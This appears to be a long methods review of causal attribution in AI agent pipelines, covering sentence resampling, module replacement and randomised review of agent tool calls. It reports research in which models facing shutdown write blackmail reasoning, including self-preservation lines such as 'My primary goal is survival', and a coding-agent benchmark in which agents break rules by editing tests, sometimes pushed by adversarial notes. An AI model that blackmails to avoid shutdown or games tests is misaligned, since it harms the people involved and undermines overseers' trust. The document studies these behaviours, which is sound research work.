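When a sentence is removed, the model may write the same idea again a few lines later, so the redraw appears to have no effect even if the idea matters. Macar and colleagues examined this in their blackmail scenario, in which the model is about to be shut down. They took 20 reasoning traces from each of four models, all ending in blackmail, and ran 100 rollouts per sentence at temperature 0.7.

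Macar and colleagues measure a sentence's resilience by counting the rounds of redrawing needed to remove its content. Each round redraws the text from the sentence onward and searches the new text for the closest match. If the match is similar enough, the next round starts there; otherwise, the procedure stops. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, the lowest scores of any category in all four models. They report that sentences that make plans or identify leverage over someone are harder to remove.

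They then recalculated each sentence's importance using only rollouts in which its content never returned. All categories of sentence had looked about equally important before this restriction. Afterward, planning sentences stood out as more important, while self-preservation sentences had a KL divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003.

The new condition can bias the estimate. Whether an idea returns depends on what happens after the redraw, and it may be related to the outcome for reasons other than the sentence's effect. Suppose that removing a sentence has no effect and half of all rollouts end in blackmail. If the idea returns in 80% of the rollouts that end in blackmail and in 20% of the others, then only 20% of the rollouts without it end in blackmail, and removing the sentence would seem to cut the rate from 50% to 20%. The bias is a particular concern for planning sentences, because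 a model can hardly write a blackmail email without planning it. Some of their high importance may come from the selection of rollouts.

### How small is the effect of self-preservation sentences?

The figure of 0.001 to 0.003 looks far below the noise floor, which averages 0.05 for six response categories and 100 rollouts per arm. Even if only two categories occurred, the floor would average 0.01. A single sentence could have a lower estimate, but an average over many sentences shouldn't be so far below the floor.

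However, the two numbers may not be comparable. Macar and colleagues define the divergence over the full set of response categories, but they don't say whether they combined rollouts from different sentences before calculating it, or how they treated categories with no responses. Combining rollouts would lower the floor. With 2,500 rollouts per arm and six categories, the divergence would average 0.002 when nothing has changed. Smoothing the counts would lower the floor much less. Adding one to each of six equally common categories lowers it only from 0.05 to about 0.045. The estimate could also be low because the response was already nearly certain at many of these sentences, so almost every rollout in both arms fell into the same category.

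The published figure therefore can't show whether the effect is zero or small. If blackmail occurs in half of the rollouts, a true divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 could correspond to a change of two to four percentage points in the blackmail rate, which an operator might care about.

In their conference abstract, Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation sentences are "not a meaningful driver of blackmail". They are more careful in their discussion, where they call the result a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether current models try to preserve themselves. That caution is right, because redrawing a sentence leaves the prompt and the model unchanged, so a tendency to avoid shutdown could shape every rollout without depending on any one sentence about it.

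### Many rollouts of a few traces, or one rollout of many

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job candidate, using eight CVs for which its answer varied. For each CV and each of four candidate names, they generated 500 reasoning traces and ran only one rollout from each sentence, far fewer than in the earlier experiment. They sorted the sentences for each CV into 32 groups of similar meaning and averaged the successive prefix differences within each group.

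A difference based on one rollout per prefix can only be −1, 0 or +1, so it gives almost no information about a particular sentence. Averaging such differences over thousands of sentences can still give a precise estimate for the group. Suppose a type of sentence appears once in each trace, answers are split evenly, and the sentence's effect varies between traces with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the average effect is 0.047 with 100 rollouts from each of the two prefixes in 20 traces, and 0.016 with one rollout from each prefix in 2,000 traces. Both designs use 4,000 rollouts, although the second also requires 2,000 original traces. Explaining why one particular run failed requires many rollouts per trace, as does estimating a KL divergence for a single sentence.

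The CV experiment also shows the difference between predicting an outcome and causing it. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a refusal 99% of the time, but its effect is tiny because the decision is already settled by the time the model writes it. Variants of "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview for all eight CVs, by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

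Many of the other effects that Macar and colleagues list are only one or two points, and they are given without intervals. The sentence "Okay, let's see", which should hardly influence a hiring decision, has an effect of −1.6 points for one CV, −1.2 for another and +2.0 for a third. This suggests that other effects of that size may also be noise. When answers are split evenly, a sentence must occur about 20,000 times for a one-point effect to lie two standard errors from zero.

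### When the text goes to a different model

The same calculation works for a pipeline of different models, as long as each model redraws its own steps with its own prompt and settings. The prefix has to include every model's private context as well as the messages between models. Redrawing a whole call requires only its recorded input. Redrawing from the middle of a model's reasoning is harder, because many model hosts don't provide the full reasoning or allow a model to continue from part of it.

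The text boundary also reduces the compute that some experiments need. If the executor receives only the planner's message, the experimenter can redraw the planner many times to learn how often each message occurs, then run the executor repeatedly on each distinct message. In the running example, the experimenter would estimate each plan's share from the planner's runs and its failure rate from the executor's. But nearly every free-form plan is worded differently, and grouping plans by meaning assumes that the wording doesn't affect the executor's behavior.

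Macar and colleagues studied a situation similar to one where a planner has seen something its executor hasn't. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 reasoning traces that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint. The model usually gave the hinted answer gradually more often as they copied more sentences. Attributing the effect to a single step would be misleading here, because it builds up from many small differences.

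The increase alone doesn't prove that the hint is responsible. Copying more of any trace makes its final answer more likely, even if the model never saw a hint. Traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be a useful control. Macar and colleagues have separate evidence that the hint changes the reasoning. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appears 30% less often when the model has seen a hint.

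In that experiment the same model wrote the text and continued it. An informal post, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, repeats it with two smaller models continuing the 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). Its author concludes that the influence carries over to them. In both cases the receiving model treats the text as the beginning of its own reasoning. An executor, however, receives a plan as a message from someone else, and may be more or less willing to question it.

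The findings about resilience also may not hold when one model passes its work to another. A single model can restore a lost idea because it still has the prompt that led to it, but an executor that never saw the original instruction can restore the idea only if the plan or its own prompt suggests it. Redrawing part of a plan might therefore have a more lasting effect in a pipeline than in one model's reasoning. If the executor also reads the original task, however, it could correct the plan just as a single model would.

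## Replacing one model's output with other text

A redraw shows only what the same model might have written instead. If a planner always writes bad plans, redrawing its plan can't show how the executor would handle a good one. To test that, an experimenter can use replacement, which means swapping a model's output for text from another source and rerunning the later steps.

*Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* does this for each of the four calls, or modules, in its retail agent: the query rewriter, the planner, the router (which chooses a tool and its arguments) and the response generator. In the main experiment, all four use GPT-4o mini, a small model. The replacements were reference outputs that a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote for every module on every task.

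### The failure index

A third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each module's output with the reference and gives it a severity sᵢ between 0 and 0.99. The failure index F combines the four severities:

F = −Σ log(1 − sᵢ)

A severity of 0.05 adds 0.05 to F, a severity of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a severity of 0.95 adds 3.0, so one serious error outweighs several mild ones. To measure a module's effect, the researchers replaced its output with the reference, reran the later modules, and averaged the drop in F over 500 tasks.

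On 111 other tasks, they tried to repair the modules by adding five corrected examples to one module's prompt. Each shows an input, the module's wrong output and the reference output.

| Module | Change in F with the reference output (500 tasks) | Change in F with corrections in the prompt (111 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriter | −0.357 | −0.191 |
| Planner | −0.817 | −0.043 |
| Router | −1.018 | +0.243 |
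| Response generator | −0.589 | −0.024 |

Adding corrections at the router, which has the largest measured effect, made the agent worse, while adding them at the rewriter, which has the smallest, helped most. After correction for multiple tests, the difference between these two repairs is statistically significant (p = 0.008), as is the harm at the router (p = 0.036), but the rewriter's gain is not (p = 0.086). Corrections also worked better at the rewriter than at the router with two other models. With Qwen3-32B, they changed F by +0.683 at the router and −0.659 at the rewriter. With Llama 4 Scout, the changes were −0.013 and −0.402.

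### How much of the effect is the module's own score

The reference is both the replacement text and the standard the judge scores against. If the judge gives text identical to the reference a severity of zero, replacing a module's output with the reference removes that module's term from F, even when nothing later in the pipeline changes. The response generator comes last, so its whole effect of 0.589 arises this way.

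In the published averages, the measured effects of the four modules add up to 2.78. The modules' own error scores add up to 2.45, the average F, so about 88% of the total comes from these scores vanishing. The remaining 0.33 is the net improvement in later modules' scores. On a smaller set of 37 airline tasks, the same calculation gives 90%.

For the router alone, the averages give only a lower bound on how much of the effect is its own score. Only the response generator comes after it, and that module's term averages 0.589, so it can't fall by more than this. At least 0.43 of the router's 1.018 must therefore be its own score, and the true share could be much larger. In a sample of 50 tasks, most router outputs had severities near 0.95, which would put the router's own term above 1.5. If the sample is typical, the response generator must have scored worse after receiving the reference action.

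Another result suggests that F partly measures resemblance to Claude's output. On the 111 test tasks, inserting the reference at the router lowered F by 2.007, but switching the router from GPT-4o mini to the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro left F almost unchanged. The planner's output may have lacked information the stronger router needed, or the stronger router may have made good choices that differed from the reference. Measuring an outcome that doesn't depend on the replacement text, such as whether the agent changed the right order, would distinguish these explanations.

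### Effects through a module and around it

An upstream change can reach the outcome through a particular module or by a route that bypasses it. In the running example, the only route is through the plan. Suppose instead that the executor also reads the instruction, and that the edited version lowers its failure rate from 0.10 to 0.08 after plan A and from 0.45 to 0.25 after plan B. An experimenter can separate the two routes by giving the executor one instruction and a plan written under the other:

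| Failure rate | Plans from the original instruction | Plans from the edited instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Executor reads the original | 0.240 | 0.135 |
| Executor reads the edited version | 0.148 | 0.097 |

The full edit lowers the failure rate by 0.143. The part of this effect that works through the plan is 0.105 if the executor reads the original instruction and 0.051 if it reads the edited one. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the executor fails less often on plan B when it reads the edited instruction, so avoiding plan B prevents fewer failures. A report of an effect "through the plan" should state which instruction the executor read. Each rollout also needs a freshly sampled plan, because reusing one recorded plan would measure the effect for that plan only.

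*Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* makes the comparison in the lower row. It replaces everything upstream of a given module with reference outputs, then compares a refreshed world, where the module runs again on its cleaner input, with a frozen world, where it keeps its original output. Later modules run again in both worlds. The effect through the module is F in the refreshed world minus F in the frozen one.

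The paper labels the module a compensator on a task if this difference is below −0.05, an amplifier if it is above +0.05, and a propagator if it is anything between. The router was a compensator on 491 of the 500 tasks, a propagator on 7 and an amplifier on 2. The paper uses the term "linguistic contract" for modules having adapted to the typical errors of the modules before them, and it treats a high share of compensators as a sign of this. But a module that does better work when it receives better input will also be labeled a compensator, whether or not it has adapted to anything.

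The effect through the response generator is −0.589, exactly the size of its replacement effect, and this match needs checking before anyone relies on the labels. Taken literally, it means that GPT-4o mini's replies to clean input scored as well as the reference replies, which is surprising for free-form text. Even the smallest non-zero severity on ten of the 500 tasks would have made the two figures visibly different. If the reference reply had been scored by mistake in the refreshed world, the compensator label would show only that the original reply contained an error. Such a mistake can't explain all the results, however, because Llama 4 Scout's router was never a compensator.

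### One run per world and a threshold of 0.05

All three agents ran at temperature 0, and *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* reports no repeated runs. A version of the method that chooses which module to repair for each task uses six reruns for three modules, or one run per world. The labels therefore apply only to a greedy pipeline and depend on temperature 0 giving the same text every time.

Single runs are acceptable for averages over 500 tasks but much less reliable for labelling a single task. Suppose that a module has no effect on a task and that F varies between runs of each world with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two single runs, one from each world, will then fall outside ±0.05 in 72% of cases, and the module will be labelled a compensator in half of those cases and an amplifier in the other half.

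The threshold is about the size of the smallest step on the judge's scale, so a small change in one score can alter the label. Near the top of the scale, the logarithm makes the effect of such changes on F much larger. Raising a severity from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.69 to F, nearly 14 times the threshold. When GPT-4o scored 200 of the same outputs as a second judge, its severities differed from Gemini's by 0.088 on average. This is disagreement between judges rather than variation in one judge's scores, but it suggests that steps of 0.05 aren't very meaningful.

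Random variation can't explain why 491 of 500 labels point the same way, and 469 still do at a higher threshold of 0.20. The exceptions are weaker evidence. The planner was an amplifier on 40 tasks, and the paper illustrates the linguistic contract with the three largest of these effects. Two of the three are +1.099, the amount F increases when one severity rises from 0.70 to 0.90. These three effects are the largest of 500 single-run differences, so chance has probably inflated them, and the researchers would need to repeat the three tasks before explaining them.

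### Why corrections can fail where replacement succeeds

A large effect from replacing the router's output with the reference output doesn't imply that adding corrections to the router's prompt would help. Corrections only change the probabilities of what the router writes, possibly for the worse, so the router may still not produce the reference output.

The paper attributes the increase in F to later modules being unable to handle the router's corrected output. A simpler explanation that fits its figures is that the corrections made the router choose the wrong tool more often, before any later module acted. The router's choice matched the reference on 42 of the 111 test tasks without the corrections and on 37 with them. With Qwen3-32B, matches fell from 22 to 12 of 49. F is 2.81 higher on average on tasks with the wrong tool, so the five lost matches account for roughly half of the 0.243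 increase.

The corrections may also have come from unsuitable tasks. On the 500 tasks that supplied them, the router picked the reference tool 97.6% of the time and chose wrongly only 12 times. The five corrections in the router's prompt all show serious mistakes in choosing a tool, so they may have taught it to avoid tools that were usually right. The difference between the two sets of tasks also weakens the comparison, because the router might have a different effect on tasks where it usually chooses the wrong tool.

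Some of the improvement at the rewriter may again come from scoring, since the corrections show the rewriter how the reference is worded. With Qwen3-32B, the corrections lowered F by 0.659, but the router still chose the reference tool on 22 of 49 tasks.

### Text that the next model would not normally receive

A replacement can also mislead when the experimenter measures the final outcome directly. Suppose the experimenter wants to know how much plan A helps in the running example and writes a version of it by hand. The planner's own versions of plan A fail 10% of the time, but the handwritten version fails 30% of the time because the executor sometimes misreads its unfamiliar layout. Switching from plan B to plan A then seems to lower the failure rate by 0.15 instead of 0.35. The experimenter would therefore predict that the edited instruction lowers the failure rate by 0.045, when the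 true reduction is 0.105.

The error can go the other way. A stronger model might write a plan A that includes file paths the planner never provides, and the executor might then fail only 2% of the time. The predicted reduction would be 0.129. Both measurements are correct for the text that the executor received, but the planner almost never writes that text, so they are weak evidence about the pipeline.

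Frozen outputs cause a similar problem, because a router's recorded choice may carry out a plan that the reference text has replaced. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* acknowledges this mismatch in its frozen world.

Macar and colleagues compared inserted and resampled text in a single model's reasoning. They used the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, and tried to discourage both actions with sentences expressing ideas such as doubt, ethical concern or a need to pause. Inserting sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models or taken from the same model's reasoning in other runs had effects close to zero on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. They then sampled candidate sentences from the model at the chosen position and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, including a 100% reduction for some targets. The pattern was similar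 when they chose positions at random instead of picking the most influential ones.

A model that reads the same tokens in the same context gives the same probabilities for what comes next, whoever wrote them. Any difference between the effects of handwritten and resampled sentences must therefore come from their wording and how it fits the context. In one example, the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" follows a remark about who can start the shutdown, and the model continues as before. In another, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" follows the model's speculation that someone might have obtained a passcode. The model then drops the idea and considers emailing the board.

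The resampled sentence is more natural there, but it is also a more specific objection. Macar and colleagues selected sentences by cosine similarity, which doesn't ensure that two sentences make equally strong points. Their experiment is good evidence that inserting generic sentences can lead researchers to underestimate how much an idea matters, but weaker evidence that this happens because the sentences are unnatural.

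The immediate reactions differed much less than the final outcomes. In the blackmail scenario, the model changed its plan within the next 128 characters after 64.7% of the handwritten sentences and 67.4% of the resampled ones. It may often have returned to its earlier plan afterward. The contrast was also less clear in mathematics, where 32.3% of resampled sentences had no immediate effect, compared with 9.2% of handwritten ones.

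The safest replacements are messages that the upstream model wrote in other runs of the same task. To test plan A, the experimenter can collect several versions of it that the planner wrote and give each to the executor. If the planner never writes a good plan, the experimenter has to use text from another source, and the result describes what the executor could do with such a plan rather than what the current pipeline does.

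### Editing and rerunning agent traces

Several automated debuggers look for the cause of a failure by rewriting a step and checking whether the run improves, whereas Shah redraws the step from the same model. A success after a rewrite is evidence that the rewrite helped only if the run would have been less likely to succeed without it.

*CausalFlow* (2026) prompts a language model for K small corrections to each step of a failed run and reruns the later steps after each correction. It counts a step as responsible for the failure if at least one of these reruns succeeds. In the running example, the executor succeeds 55% of the time after plan B. If a run with plan B fails and three corrections change only the plan's punctuation, at least one rerun succeeds with probability 1 − 0.45³, or 91%, and the plan is counted as responsible. Even if unedited reruns succeed only 5% of the time, five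 useless corrections to a step would make it appear responsible in 23% of cases. The prompt for the corrections also includes feedback about the failure, so the corrected text may contain information that the original agent could not have had.

*DoVer* (2025) forms a hypothesis about a failure, edits a message or plan to test it, and reruns the system from that point. According to its abstract, this turned 18–28% of failed trials into successes and confirmed or refuted 30–60% of the hypotheses. The abstract doesn't give the number of reruns per hypothesis or the success rate of reruns without edits. If about a fifth of failed trials would succeed when rerun without edits, the edits might contribute very little.

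*DoVer* also finds that several different edits can each repair the same task, and concludes that blaming a single step often makes no sense. That is plausible, since many failures have more than one remedy, but chance could produce the same observation. If unedited reruns succeed 20% of the time, at least two of five edits that have no effect will appear to work in 26% of tasks.

*AgenTracer* (2025) labels the responsible step in failed runs by using replays with altered steps and planted faults, then trains an 8-billion-parameter model on the labels. According to the abstract, this model outperforms much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18.18%, which suggests that the labels contain useful information. The abstract doesn't state how many replays support each label. A planted fault has a known location, which avoids some of the uncertainty, but it may not resemble the mistakes agents make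 on their own.

In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) study whether one type of error leads to another. They take recorded runs in which error A comes before error B, use GPT-4o to rewrite the step containing A, and run the agent again with all tool outputs held at their original values. One GPT-4o judge checks that A is gone, and another checks whether B remains. B disappeared in 57.5% of 294 live trials.

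How often B would disappear in a rerun without any edit is unknown. The effect formula compares the edited rerun with the recorded run, and the researchers selected only recorded runs that contain B. Each trial can therefore support the hypothesis or be neutral, but cannot count against it. If B would have disappeared from 30% of unedited reruns, the effect of the edits would be 27.5 percentage points instead of 57.5.

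The standard for accepting a causal link is also low. Hou and colleagues require B to disappear in more than 15% of trials, and a link can pass on a single trial. Of the 13 proposed links, 12 passed. The median link had 16 trials, so three disappearances would be enough. If the edit has no effect and B disappears from 30% of reruns by chance, a link with 16 trials still passes 90% of the time.

Judging errors can also make B seem to disappear. In 9.9% of the live trials, the second judge found B in neither the original run nor the rerun, although annotators had marked B in the original. If the judge misses B only in the rerun, the trial counts as a success for the edit. Tool outputs are also fixed, so an agent with a corrected search query still receives the results of the old one. Hou and colleagues recognise that their estimates therefore cover only the effect that passes through the agent's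 reasoning.

To make the missing comparison, the experimenter would rerun each trace from the same point with the original step in place, using the same judge and fixed tool outputs. Another useful control is to have GPT-4o reword the step while leaving error A in it. If B disappears as often after the rewording as after the repair, removing A was not the reason B disappeared.

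## Randomising interventions during live runs

The debuggers that edit recorded runs often lack a fair comparison, because nobody reruns the same trace without the edit. An experimenter can get that comparison by deciding at random, while the agent is working, whether to intervene. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) do this in *Knowing When to Intervene* with agents that call tools and an agent that writes code.

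### A coin flip at every eligible step

In the tool experiments, when an agent proposes a call, such as cancelling a customer's order, the test program holds the call and flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, a second model reviews the call. Otherwise, the call goes ahead. The run continues from there, with a new flip for each later proposal. Unlike Shah's redraws, this method never requires the experimenter to restore an earlier state, so tools with lasting side effects pose no special difficulty.

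The reviewer is GPT-6 Luna, set to a high level of reasoning. On the retail tasks, it receives the store's policy, the tool descriptions, the conversation and the proposed call, but it can't query the store's database. It can approve the call, replace it, or suggest a question for the customer. The experiment measures the effect of sending a call to review, whether or not the reviewer changes it. If the reviewer approved nine calls in ten unchanged, an average effect of 2 percentage points would mean an average of 20 points for the calls it changed.

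The design comes from medicine. *Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) proposed it for developing phone-based health programs, where an app might randomly choose whether to send a prompt, many times per participant. Most randomised tests of AI agents randomise only once per run. For example, Arena, which publishes leaderboards of AI models, picks an agent's main model at random for each user session. That shows which model does better overall, but not when in a session a different choice would help.

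Because proposed calls are assigned to review by coin flip, regardless of their content, the comparison avoids the bias of ordinary logs, where an operator would send the most suspicious calls to review.

### Three effects of a review

The effect of reviewing one call depends on what happens at the later calls. Sawarni and colleagues write it as

b(h; π) = E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | H = h],

where h is everything recorded before the coin flip, 1 and 0 stand for review and no review, and π is the rule that governs all later reviews. They call this difference a blip. They average it over groups of similar moments, such as all proposals to cancel an order, and estimate three quantities for each group:

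- the effect of one review when coin flips still decide all later reviews
- the effect of one review when no later review follows
- the policy gain, which is the change in the expected outcome from reviewing every call in the group, and no others, compared with never reviewing anything.

The planner and executor can show how these differ. Suppose a reviewer can check the plan, the executor's result, or both. Reviewing the plan always replaces plan B with plan A, and reviewing the result repairs four failures in five, whatever the plan. The failure rate is then 0.24 with no review, 0.10 with only the plan reviewed, 0.048 with only the result reviewed, and 0.02 with both reviewed.

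| Fall in the failure rate | One review, later reviews random | One review, no later review | Policy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.084 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Result | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.192 |
| Plan and result | 0.110 | 0.138 | 0.220 |

Reviewing the plan lowers the failure rate by 0.14 if no later review follows. If a coin flip decides whether the reviewer also checks the result, the reduction is only 0.084, because half of the time the second review would have repaired most of the failures anyway. No review follows the check of the result, so the first two figures for that check are the same. Its policy gain is larger because the policy never reviews plans, which leaves more failures to repair than in the experiment, where half of the plans have already been reviewed.

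An operator who can do only one review per run should review the result, which lowers the failure rate by 0.192, rather than the plan, which lowers it by 0.14. Adding a review of the plan would then lower the rate by only another 0.028. The operator couldn't get these figures from the table's first column alone.

The first quantity also depends on the coin's bias. If the reviewer checks the result with probability p, reviewing the plan lowers the failure rate by 0.14 × (1 − 0.8p), which is 0.084 for a fair coin and 0.039 at p = 0.9. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, derives the same kind of dependence for phone prompts that lose their effect when they arrive in close succession. In another of Qian's examples, an early treatment makes a person less likely to be eligible for a later one, so the benefit of the early treatment shrinks by the benefit lost later. The same issue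 arises with agents, because a review can change how many calls the agent later makes.

### Weighting by the chance of review

Sawarni and colleagues estimate the first quantity with inverse probability weighting, which weights each observation by one divided by the probability of its assignment. A fair coin gives every observation a weight of 2, so an unfair coin shows the purpose of the weights more clearly.

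The planner produces plan A in 600 of 1,000 hypothetical runs and plan B in the other 400. The experimenter reviews plan A with probability 0.2 and plan B with probability 0.8, and nobody reviews the results.

| | Runs | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, reviewed | 120 | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| Plan B, reviewed | 320 | 32 | 1.25 | 40 |
| Plan A, not reviewed | 480 | 48 | 1.25 | 60 |
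| Plan B, not reviewed | 80 | 36 | 5 | 180 |

The raw failure rates are 44 in 440, or 10%, with review and 84 in 560, or 15%, without it. The apparent benefit of 5 percentage points is far too small because the unreviewed runs are mostly plan A. Weighting corrects this imbalance. Each plan B had a one-in-five chance of going unreviewed, so each unreviewed plan B counts as five plans. The weighted totals are 100 failures in 1,000 runs with review and 240 in 1,000 without, which gives the correct reduction of 14 percentage points.

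Weighting alone gives noisy estimates because a few heavily weighted runs can dominate the total. Sawarni and colleagues therefore add predictions of the outcome, a method called augmented inverse probability weighting. At each decision, a separate statistical model trained on other runs uses the history to predict the outcome with and without review. The method takes the difference between these two predictions and corrects it using the weighted error of the prediction for the option used in that run.

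For example, suppose a run has just produced plan B and a fair coin decides whether the plan is reviewed. The predicted failure rate is 0.10 with review and 0.45 without it, a difference of −0.35. If the run gets no review and fails, the prediction of 0.45 was too low by 0.55. The correction doubles this error, so the run's score is −0.35 − 1.10 = −1.45. If the run gets no review and succeeds, the score is −0.35 + 0.90 = +0.55. A single score is not a reliable estimate, but the scores average −0.35 because 45% of these unreviewed runs fail.

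The average is still correct even if the predictions are wrong. With a prediction of 0.30 both with and without review, unreviewed runs would score −0.30 on average and reviewed ones −0.40, which again gives −0.35 overall. The average stays correct because the experimenter knows the probability of each coin flip. Good predictions only reduce noise. For plan B, correct ones lower the variance of a score from 0.98 to 0.68, so the estimate needs about 30% fewer runs than with weighting alone.

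### Subtracting the effects of later reviews

Weighting becomes impractical for estimating the effect of a review with no later reviews. If ten more calls come after it, the coin must land tails ten times in a row, which happens in only one run in 1,024. About two of 2,280 runs would qualify, each with a weight of 1,024 for the later flips alone.

A structural nested mean model lets the experimenter use all the runs. Vansteelandt and Joffe (2014), in *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation*, describe how such a model subtracts the effects of a series of treatments from the outcome one at a time, starting with the last. James Robins developed it for medical records, in which doctors choose each dose partly by how the patient responded to earlier ones. Assigning interventions by coin flip avoids that problem, but the experimenter must still subtract the effects of later interventions from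 the outcome.

In the example with two reviews and fair coins, the experimenter first estimates the effect of reviewing the result. This review lowers the failure rate by 0.192 when the plan was not reviewed and by 0.08 when it was. The experimenter then adds these amounts back to the runs in which the result was reviewed, which raises their failure rate from 0.048 to 0.24 for unreviewed plans and from 0.02 to 0.10 for reviewed plans. All runs now have the failure rate they would have had without a review of the result, and comparing reviewed with unreviewed plans gives the correct fall of 0.14.

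The extra assumption is that the model correctly describes how the effect of a review varies with the history. If the experimenter assumes that reviewing the result has the same effect in every run, the estimated effect is 0.136, which is the correct average. But adding 0.136 back to every run with a reviewed result gives corrected failure rates of 0.128 for reviewed plans and 0.212 for unreviewed ones, a difference of 0.084 instead of the correct 0.14. Collecting more runs would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

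*Knowing When to Intervene* assumes that each effect is a weighted sum of recorded features. This follows a method for sequences of treatments from *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation* (Lewis and Syrgkanis, 2020). For the retail agent, it uses 24 features, including which tools the agent proposes, whether an earlier call returned an error and whether a review has already changed a proposal. The weights differ between four phases of the task, such as before and after the agent has identified the customer.

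*Living forwards or understanding backwards* (2026) compares the two approaches on medical questions and shows that both require every treatment to have some chance of occurring and no unrecorded factor to influence both the treatment and the outcome. Assigning treatments by coin flip guarantees both conditions. The nested model also requires researchers to specify the form of the effects correctly. Qian considers such models impractical for trials with hundreds of decision points per person unless researchers add restrictive assumptions. Agent runs usually have far fewer decisions, but they can still have more than the simple features capture.

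The experimenter also cannot verify the form of the nested model by checking that it agrees with weighting on the first quantity. Sawarni and colleagues find almost identical estimates from the two methods and explain that randomising with a fair coin makes this likely even if the model is wrong. The constant-effect model also gets the average effect of reviewing the result exactly right but fails on the plan.

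To calculate a policy's gain, the model adjusts each run's outcome at every decision where the coin flip's result differed from the policy's choice. It adds the estimated effect of a review if the policy would have reviewed a call that the flip left unreviewed, and subtracts it if the flip led to a review that the policy would have skipped. Each policy needs its own fitted model, because the effect of one review depends on which reviews follow.

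### Checking the model against direct rollouts

The retail experiment used τ-bench Retail, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers. Sawarni and colleagues wrote a variant of each of its 114 tasks and ran all 228 tasks ten times each, with the small model GPT-5 nano as the agent. They used these 2,280 randomised rollouts to compute the estimates for every group of calls.

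When later reviews were assigned at random, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls raised the success rate for both calls that read the store's records and calls that change them. Among individual tools, the 95% intervals for the effect were above zero for cancelling an order and changing an order's items, but included zero for changing the payment method. With Claude Haiku 5.5 as the agent, the effect over all reading calls was close to zero, but positive for calls that fetch a customer's account details. If this finding holds up, an operator using that agent could skip most reviews of reading calls and review only those that fetch account details.

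Sawarni and colleagues also tested the nested model by running nine review policies with GPT-5 nano, using 456 new rollouts for each. One policy, for instance, reviews all calls that fetch order details and no others. The direct and model-based estimates both showed a gain for all nine policies. Their 95% intervals overlapped every time, and the direct estimate fell inside the model-based interval for eight policies.

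The one miss is not evidence against the model. If both methods were correct and equally precise, a direct estimate would fall inside the other method's 95% interval only 83% of the time, or for between seven and eight of the nine policies on average, because it has sampling error of its own. But the check is too coarse to reveal small errors. With 456 independent rollouts per arm and a success rate near one half, the direct estimate of a gain is uncertain by about 6.5 points in each direction, so the nested model could be wrong by several points without failing the test. The nine comparisons also use the same 2,280 rollouts, so an unlucky sample would affect many of them together.

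Testing the nine policies directly took 4,104 rollouts. If the never-review baseline took another 456, the total was 4,560, twice the size of the randomised experiment. The saving depends on the number of policies. At these sizes, testing one policy directly takes 912 rollouts including the baseline, and the two approaches take the same number of rollouts at four policies. An operator considering only one or two policies would do better to test them directly, which also avoids the assumption about the form of the effects. The randomised rollouts are more useful to somebody who doesn't yet know which calls to review, because they can also be used to evaluate policies the experimenter thinks of later.

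### Adversarial notes to a coding agent

ImpossibleBench gives a model programming problems with tests that contradict each other, so the only way to pass is to break the rules, for example by editing the tests. Sawarni and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 Flash on 103 problems, six times each with the original tests and six times each with contradictory ones. The model had up to six attempts per run and could stop and report that the tests were inconsistent. After each of the first five failed attempts, a coin flip decided whether it received a neutral note or an adversarial one encouraging a forbidden shortcut. The outcome was whether the run ended in a detected violation, so a positive effect means harm. The analysis covers 1,218 of the 1,236 runs because the other 18 had no final outcome.

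| When the agent received the note | Rise in rule violations, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After the first failed attempt | 3.3 | 0.6 to 6.1 |
| After the fifth, with one attempt left | 9.4 | 2.9 to 15.9 |
| Fewer than 50% of tests passing | 0.3 | −1.7 to 2.2 |
| At least 80% passing, but not all | 5.7 | 2.3 to 9.2 |

Sawarni and colleagues conclude that the agent is easier to mislead when it has few attempts left or only a few failing tests. The evidence is stronger for the claim about failing tests. If the estimates are roughly independent, the last two rows differ by 5.4 points (interval 1.4 to 9.4), while the first and fifth attempts differ by 6.1 points with an interval of −1.0 to 13.2, which includes zero.

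Even a clear difference would not show that running out of attempts makes the agent more vulnerable, because only the note is randomised, not whether a run reaches a fifth failure. Runs that get that far involve harder or contradictory problems, and agents that have neither given up nor already broken a rule. The definition of the effect may also contribute to the difference. If later notes remain random, some runs with a neutral first note receive an adversarial one afterwards and break the rules anyway, which reduces the measured effect of the first note. The fifth note's effect is not reduced this way because no notes follow it.

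A policy's gain can differ greatly from the effect of a single intervention, as it does for the group of moments when the agent has already received an adversarial note. A policy that sends notes only at these moments can never send the first one, so it sends none and its gain is zero by definition, however strongly a second note affects the agent.

### Groups of moments instead of single failures

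In one of the retail runs that Sawarni and colleagues show, the reviewer replaces an invalid request to exchange an item, and the task then succeeds. That run alone can't show whether the task would have failed without the review. The experiment can only show how much reviews help on average at similar moments. Sawarni and colleagues suggest also using their estimates to score the impact of individual decisions, but these scores are predicted from the recorded features. Two exchange requests with the same features get the same score, even if one contains a fatal mistake and the other is harmless. To investigate a particular failure, an experimenter still has to replay that run.

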